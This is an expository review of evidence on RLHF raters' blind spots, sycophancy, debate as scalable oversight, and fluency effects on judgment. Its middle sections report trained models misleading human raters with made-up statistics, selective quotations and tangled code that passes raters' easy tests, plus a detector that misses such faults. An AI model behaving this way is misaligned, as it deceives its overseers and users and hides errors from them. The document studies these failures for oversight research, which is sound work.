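A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF. In a first round without the tone instructions, refusing a request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the second round, answers that sounded more assertive scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. Longer answers also scored higher, until they became repetitive.

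Crowdworkers also had trouble judging different faults separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. They seem to have decided that the answers were bad and assumed they contained errors. This would make separate accuracy ratings less useful than they look, because raters may also mark an answer as accurate because they like it.

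### Agreement with the user

Raters might also reward *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic used in training its models that records crowdworkers' choices between two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then used a regression with signed variables, like those in a crossed design, to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

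No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so training on this dataset encourages a model both to agree with the user and to be truthful, and these aims conflict when the user is wrong.

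Sharma and colleagues then tested crowdworkers on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared an answer that agreed convincingly with a user's false belief and an answer that corrected the user and explained why. The belief was the user's rather than their own, so they had reason to choose the false answer only if it persuaded them. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder.

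The preference model used to train Claude 2, a model trained partly on human choices, was more easily misled. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. It preferred false answers to bare corrections 95% of the time, but those corrections gave no reasons, so that figure partly measures a preference for explanations. The false answers were also unusually strong, because a model instructed to agree with the user wrote 4,096 versions of each and another preference model picked the best. The test measures how well raters resist carefully selected falsehoods, which ordinary training might not produce.

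More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak on average but strong in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who compare two models' answers on a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, and the researchers compared the grades of the preferred and rejected answers.

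| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When the two answers differed in agreement, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% of the time in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Cheng and others had earlier found a similar pattern in four datasets, with small differences between preferred and rejected answers.

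Some of this preference is harmless, because a user who is right deserves agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning people slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. Voting for a favourite answer on a public website may be a different task from paid annotation in a study of values, which could explain part of the difference.

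These figures are correlations, and two different models usually wrote the answers in a Chatbot Arena pair, so the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete. The grading model matched the majority view of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples, so its errors could be about as large as some of the gaps. It measured only agreement, so these results would not show a preference for long or confident answers.

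Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by type of claim and rebalancing it before training. Developers who check only the average could miss the 23-point gap, because Chatbot Arena's overall gap is less than nine points.

### How training enlarges a small error

A rater error that affects few answers at first can affect many after training. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 60% of plausible wrong answers and 20% of awkward wrong answers. A model is right half the time. Awkward errors make up 40% of its answers, and plausible errors make up the remaining 10%. The raters' overall approval rate is then

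$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.54.$$

Training turns all the awkward errors into plausible ones and changes nothing else. Approval rises to

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70.$$

A developer who tracks approval sees it rise by 16 percentage points, but the model is still right only half the time. The raters' false positive rate has risen from 28% to 60%, and their accuracy has fallen from 76% to 60%. They apply exactly the same standards as before, but the model now gives them more of the kinds of answers that they judge badly.

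The raters reward correctness, but they also reward making errors plausible. Correcting an awkward error raises its chance of approval from 20% to 80%, while making it plausible raises the chance to 60%. Making the error plausible therefore brings two-thirds of the increase that correcting it would, and may be much easier to learn on a hard problem. Once an error is plausible, correcting it raises approval only from 60% to 80%, so the incentive to be right is a third as large as it is for an awkward error.

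### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF leads models to mislead human raters. Earlier work, including the misconceptions test, had instructed models to mislead or agree, but this study did not ask for misleading answers. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, without telling raters which version had written an answer.

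The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reference answers came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

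The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. The other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. There was not enough rating data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers first watched how raters worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

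Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, rated the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run tests. The team had dismissed ten applicants from each group after a trial round, including some who accepted all of the model's claims, so the remaining raters were probably better than average.

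| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three comparisons. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward, by 23.5 with the general reward and by 18.3 for programming. The study's abstract gives the 24.1 and 18.3 figures as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

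Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If each answer received one verdict, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose but not by how much. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading comparisons, and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

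The raters tried just as hard after the model was trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

### What changed in the wrong answers

Before training, the reading model's arguments often had obvious flaws. It made up irrelevant evidence, or argued first for one answer and then for the other. After training, it stuck to one answer and supported it with more convincing made-up evidence or selective quotations from the passage. In one case it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

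The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters found it hard to follow, so they relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The model's version from before training passed 58.3% of them, but its clear structure let a rater find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the same algorithm but rewarded them for actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, their wrong answers came with unconvincing explanations that left raters unsure. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

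Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as certainly correct. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in verdicts at 75% confidence. These confidence ratings are not reliable measures of belief, because the payment scheme discouraged raters from reporting doubt. For a program, "unsure" paid $2, while a verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so guessing at 75% confidence never paid less than answering "unsure".

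An automated check did not help either. Other researchers had almost perfectly identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model by examining the model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their programming model, it did little better than chance, so a detector that works on planted faults may miss faults that training has produced.

### Time limits, rewards and model size

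The time limit is the most obvious weakness of the reading task. To finish a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, raters would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, far faster than people normally read. At best, they could look up a few quotations. The false positive rates therefore apply to hurried checking, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or greater skill would have reduced the effect. But much preference data comes from hurried people. Visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena, for example, may spend only about a minute. The time limit is less of a problem for the programming task, where raters had ten minutes and could run the code.

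The programming reward is open to a different criticism. It rewarded passing two easy tests, so a model that learned to pass easy tests and fail hard ones was doing exactly what it was rewarded for. Raters who relied on similar tests were then bound to be vulnerable. The reward closely matched real verdicts, so it is a fair imitation of those raters, but we can learn little from it about reviewers who read code line by line or use a thorough set of tests.

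Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each. A larger model could produce more persuasive errors, but it could also reach the right answer more easily and so gain less from persuasion.

### The challenge to the reading results

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the original study's code and reports problems that the study does not mention. During training, the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

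When they reran the original training, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But the model had learned to choose the same letter on about 98% of questions, regardless of the passage. They then gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the passage available, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

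One of Chandna and colleagues' own runs counts against their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original failure. They cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. They define *reward hacking* as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and in this run accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. Since missing text alone did not reproduce the original pattern, the older model or its prompts must have contributed. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. If accuracy stays at chance while people approve more answers, the model is still misleading them. They did not run a new test with raters, which would be needed to show whether this happened.

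The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in for them. They added that widely used training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they had neither told the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. The first point is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, since a developer who wants correct answers would let that model read the text. The study had also presented its method as standard practice.

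The measurements of human raters still hold despite these faults. Raters who had the full passage accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. But the reading experiment is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF tends to produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

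The programming result is more reliable, because the training code cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, the code also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model without these limits, so we can't tell from their work how much of the 18-point rise would remain.

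Developers can make the same before-and-after comparison on their own models. To detect a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 48%, they would need about 110 independent verdicts on wrong answers from each version.

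## Testing whether hearing both sides makes judges more accurate

A rater who is about to accept a wrong answer usually hears nothing against it. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to point out the error. In experiments, whether this made judges more accurate depended heavily on what they could see. Debate made no difference when judges could look through the source, but it helped when the source was hidden from them. Results have been mixed on problems where judges see everything the debaters see.

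Experiments from before 2025 used debaters and model judges much weaker than today's, so their results about models are now out of date. Their findings about human judges should go out of date more slowly.

### Judges who could open the story

Two experiments from 2022 used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues later used to test raters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each writer had 500 characters to defend one answer, right or wrong, and could attach up to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, so even those defending a wrong answer had a reason to be convincing.

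The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. They rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both sides' extracts, and the story with both the extracts and the arguments. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. A quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments.

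The writers had worked independently, so neither side responded to the other's arguments. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. They also kept only the better-performing half of the 32 judges they tried out, and allowed five minutes for each judgment. Judges could decline to answer. Under one payment scheme, they earned more on average by declining when they were less than 60% sure, and under a stricter one, when they were less than 75% sure.

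| Payment scheme and material | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% scheme, story and extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% scheme, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% scheme, story and extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% scheme, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When judges did answer under the 60% scheme, they were right 81% of the time without the arguments and 78% with them. Under the 75% scheme they were right 83% of the time either way. The arguments made no statistically significant difference, though with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

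In both experiments, the comparison group already had the extracts that each side had chosen. The experiments therefore tested whether advocacy helps a judge who has the evidence from both sides, and found no sign that it did.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the full story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quoted from the story. The judge could question the debaters, gave an updated probability each round, and decided when to end the debate.

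The researchers ran 413 sessions, each with a human judge. People argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting belief was between 45% and 55%, so hiding the story worked as intended. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after a human consultancy. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful gold label.

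The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team began running consultancies months after the debates, with a partly different group of judges. But the difference understates the effect on false claims, because the 74% includes cases where the consultant told the truth. Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, compared with 16% of the time in debates between people.

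GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 13% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended it, and in 22% of GPT-4's debates. Judges' overall accuracy was similar in the two formats, 80% for consultancy and 78% for debate, because they also rejected a quarter of the right answers that GPT-4 defended as a consultant. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers unconvincingly and often repeated quotations it had already used, so a judge questioning it alone could often tell when its answer was wrong. Hearing an opponent helped judges when a person argued convincingly for the wrong answer.

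The judges' scores are less encouraging than their accuracy. A judge's score was $\log_2 p$, where $p$ was their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% at once, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 points of their loss. Debate judges were overconfident too, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

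### What went wrong in the debates judges lost

Michael and colleagues read the transcripts of the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes of each error, often more than one.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
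| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Each column covers only about 25 wrong verdicts, so one verdict accounts for about four percentage points. Even so, the main problems clearly differ. In a consultancy, the judge has to guess what the consultant is leaving out. The honest side in a debate can supply that information, but it may choose badly what to present, or the judge may overlook what it presents.

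Some of these errors have simple remedies. A judge who stops after one round gives the debaters no chance to refute each other's opening statements, and in another 8% of the lost debates the judge switched sides and stopped immediately. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

The low figure for rhetoric and style is weak evidence that wording matters little. The researchers had to infer causes from transcripts and participants' comments, and a judge swayed by a fluent argument may believe the evidence persuaded them.

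### Debaters that models had optimised to persuade

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and made them more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and debates and consultancies had the same total limit of 900 words.

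The team chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates based on how well they agreed with each other and how well they explained themselves, without using gold labels. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Model judges also received the same debates and consultancies.

| Debaters and judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
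| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The unaided figures in the upper two rows are the judges' starting beliefs. The 60% comes from 24 different questions, so the 28-point gain for human judges is approximate. A model judge that read the whole story got 92.5% right, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between unaided accuracy and accuracy with the full text.

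Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' persuasiveness by changing the model and the amount of selection. As debaters became more persuasive, a model judge's accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. Selection helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they defended the wrong one. This directly supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though only for one kind of question and with models from 2023.

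The human judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than in the earlier experiment. In debates without questions from the judge, throwing out every verdict below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The model judges were overconfident. Some reversed their verdict when the experimenters changed only the order of the answers, and in a quarter of those cases the model's confidence was above 98% both times.

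### Why debate started to work

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their result differed from the null results of 2022. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a dishonest debater had to expect a reply. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story, whereas the 2022 judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

Later findings make the extra rounds and the questions less likely explanations. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were exactly as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when someone could question the debaters during it. The model judges in that experiment did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used QuALITY, reports that a model judge did as well with one turn as with two.

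The most likely explanation is that the story was hidden from judges and the baseline changed. In 2022, the comparison group saw extracts from both sides. In the later experiments, consultancy judges saw extracts from only one side and unaided judges saw none, so the measured benefit of debate included the effect of the additional evidence as well as the effect of the arguments.

### What a verified quotation proves

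Both positive results relied on verified quotations. In Michael and colleagues' system, the debater marked a stretch of the story and the judge saw it highlighted, with a guarantee that it was verbatim. Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the text and tagged exact matches as verified and all others as unverified. They instructed judges to trust only verified quotations, but some model judges believed unverified ones.

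Verifying a quotation proves that its words are in the story, but not that they are relevant or that the next paragraph doesn't reverse their meaning. One of the 2022 questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the same lines, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer arguing for the wrong answer added that such masters are probably bounty hunters. The correct reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show this. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

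The researchers tested how much the quotations contributed by using GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, with quotations only, arguments only, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a lying debater could make up a different story and nothing the judge saw would contradict it. It was highest with quotations alone. In consultancy, too, adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate. The human judges may have judged similarly, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

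### A gullible judge can also improve

Debate can therefore make judges more accurate without making them any harder to persuade. Suppose a judge believes any claim that comes with a genuine quotation, and abandons it only if the other side produces a plainer one. A consultant can always find something to quote, so this judge accepts everything and is right half the time. Now add an opponent. If 80% of the stories contain a line that settles the question, and the honest side finds it, the judge gets those questions right and guesses on the rest:

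$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

Accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, but the judge is as gullible as before and would still believe a liar whenever nobody could quote the decisive evidence.

In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a separate case for each answer, but the two advocates never respond to each other. Comparing it with debate helps separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the advocates' replies. The self-play study tested both, along with ordinary consultancy, which uses a single consultant. On questions the study classed as easy, the model judge got 73.5% right with ordinary consultancy, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing a case for each side therefore accounts for nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy on the easy questions and about 60% of it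 on the hard ones, and the replies can explain at most the rest.

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment did better with human debates than with human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). This was presumably because half of what the debate judges saw came from someone with a reason to show what the other side was hiding. Such an opponent helps a supervisor whose AI knows things they don't, but not one who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

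### When the judge sees everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine sets of 128 questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges were models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

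Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the experimenters chose which answer the consultant argued for. Compared with leaving the judge unaided, debate helped on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, though not as much as letting the judge read the article. A judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate when no information was hidden. These results are what we would expect if most of debate's benefit in the earlier experiments came from the evidence it gave the judge.

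Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation. Developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge arguments, so the models acting as judges may have made poor use of debates that would have helped a better-trained judge. They also found that choosing the most persuasive of several arguments had little effect on judges' accuracy, and that stronger debaters improved accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

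Debate did best when the models chose their own answers. In open consultancy, the judge accepted the consultant's choice equally often whether it was right or wrong ($d' = 0$). Training the consultant on these verdicts would reward its mistakes as readily as its correct answers. In open debate, one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposed it. The judge then became slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones, which reduced the risk of rewarding mistakes.

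### A critic that knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. They used recent models and hid nothing from the judge. A *proposer* wrote a solution and defended it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, the *critic*, also read the solution and said whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule that turns one grid into another. The judge's decisions were compared with the true results, which came from hidden tests for the programming problems and a hidden grid for each puzzle.

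They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, the average of the $F_1$ scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The $F_1$ for a verdict is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, $FP$ the number of times the judge wrongly gave it, and $FN$ the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. A judge who accepts all of 90 correct and 10 wrong answers is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

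| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Right verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
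| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the changes for the other two were indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got a simpler prompt, because the judge became more accurate under consultancy.

The debater's lead over the judge at solving problems does not reliably predict whether debate will help. Debate helped in the first row, where the lead was 9 points, but had no effect in the last row, where it was 13. Elasky and colleagues found that how well each model could tell a right solution from a wrong one was a better predictor. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better at this than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. For the other two, critic and judge were about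 equal, so the critic had nothing useful to add.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In a review of transcripts, the judges that gained from debate nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge usually did this too when only the proposer spoke, but when there was also a critic, it mostly summarised the two speeches and picked one instead of solving the problem itself.

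In the three pairs that gained, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Consultancy had made judges more willing to agree with the proposer, whether it was right or wrong, and the critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input that would break the program. The Opus 4.5 judge was partly an exception. It had been too reluctant to accept right answers, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

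The critic's opening statement provided all of the gain in accuracy. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not raise accuracy as much as adding a critic did, so the gain did not come only from more computation.

These results go further than the hidden-story experiments because the judge could see the whole problem and still did better with a critic. But there are only five pairs, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three and absent in two. The results therefore don't show whether a careful judge would gain from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would gain from a much better one.

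In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with the critic present was within three points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic would have scored about the same. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check the critic's claims. But the critic was free to give its own assessment and gained nothing by winning, so the scores alone can't show whether the judges would have caught a critic that was trying to mislead them.

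A developer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic. The developer can compare how well the critic and the unaided judge tell right from wrong on a few hundred answers with gold labels, then read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The labelled answers need to resemble the work the critic will later review.

### How well the liars lied

An experiment can show that debate helps judges reject plausible falsehoods only if its falsehoods are plausible, and most of the debaters defending false answers in these experiments were weak. The models that Khan and colleagues used often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, because their developers had trained them to be honest. The team reduced the problem by choosing the most tempting wrong answers, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The proposers in Elasky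 and colleagues' study defended their own honest mistakes.

The human debaters were the best liars in these experiments, so the fall in wrong answers accepted, from 40% to 16%, is the strongest evidence that an opponent protects judges from a skilled liar. But Michael and colleagues caution that their debaters may have missed a better dishonest strategy. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also mild optimisation compared with training a model to win through thousands of debates.

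The judges of the hidden-story debates had no stake in the answers either. The questions were about invented events in science fiction stories, and the judges began almost exactly undecided. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate judges would be when they already believe the wrong answer.

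## Testing whether clear, confident or lengthy wording sways judges

Michael and colleagues read the transcripts of lost debates, which is an unreliable way to find out whether wording swayed the judge. Researchers can test this more directly by changing how one side presents its case, keeping the facts the same, and counting how many verdicts change. Psychologists have long run such tests on readers of trivia, news and scientific explanations. In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran one on people judging debates between AI systems.

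### Why an easy claim feels true

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. The best-known evidence is the *illusory truth effect*, in which a statement seems truer to people who have encountered it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the usual experiment. Participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes some of the old statements with new ones. The effect is the difference in ratings between the old and new statements. Researchers have found it in people from 5 to 80 years old, and with trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

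The effect also grows with exposure. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times, and people rated a statement as truer the more often they had seen it. The usual explanation is that fluency and truth often go together in daily life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth.

Repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who have the knowledge to reject it. Fazio and colleagues had participants mark 176 statements as true or false. Most people know the answer to half of them, such as whether the Pacific is the largest ocean, and few know the answer to the rest, such as whether Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett. Half of the statements had appeared earlier in the session. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses the data from 39 participants, reports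 that people tended to rely on fluency (how easily a statement is processed) even for statements they had knowledge about. Some participants may not have known particular facts that most people know. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect among people who accept climate science and were reading claims against it, which is harder to attribute to ignorance.

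Nearly all of this evidence concerns repetition, so it may not apply to a judge reading a well-written argument for the first time. Results are less consistent for other ways of making a statement easier to process. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, experiments that varied the visual contrast of the text gave mixed results. Restating a point therefore probably helps a debater somewhat, but there is weaker evidence that clear prose alone makes a claim more believable.

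### Feeling that one understands

A judge can also mistake a feeling of understanding for actual understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. This overestimate, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. That is a concern for supervision because AI systems often have to explain mechanisms, such as why a program works or why a treatment should help.

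In these experiments, people overrated what they already knew. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends the idea to what people read. It suggests that people think they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they believe its source has authority.

Technical detail that explains nothing can still make a poor explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones restated it. Some of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the neuroscience raised people's ratings, especially of the bad explanations,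 although experts thought it made the good ones worse. When people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, they usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. This last case is the closest to a debate in which only the dishonest side sounds expert.

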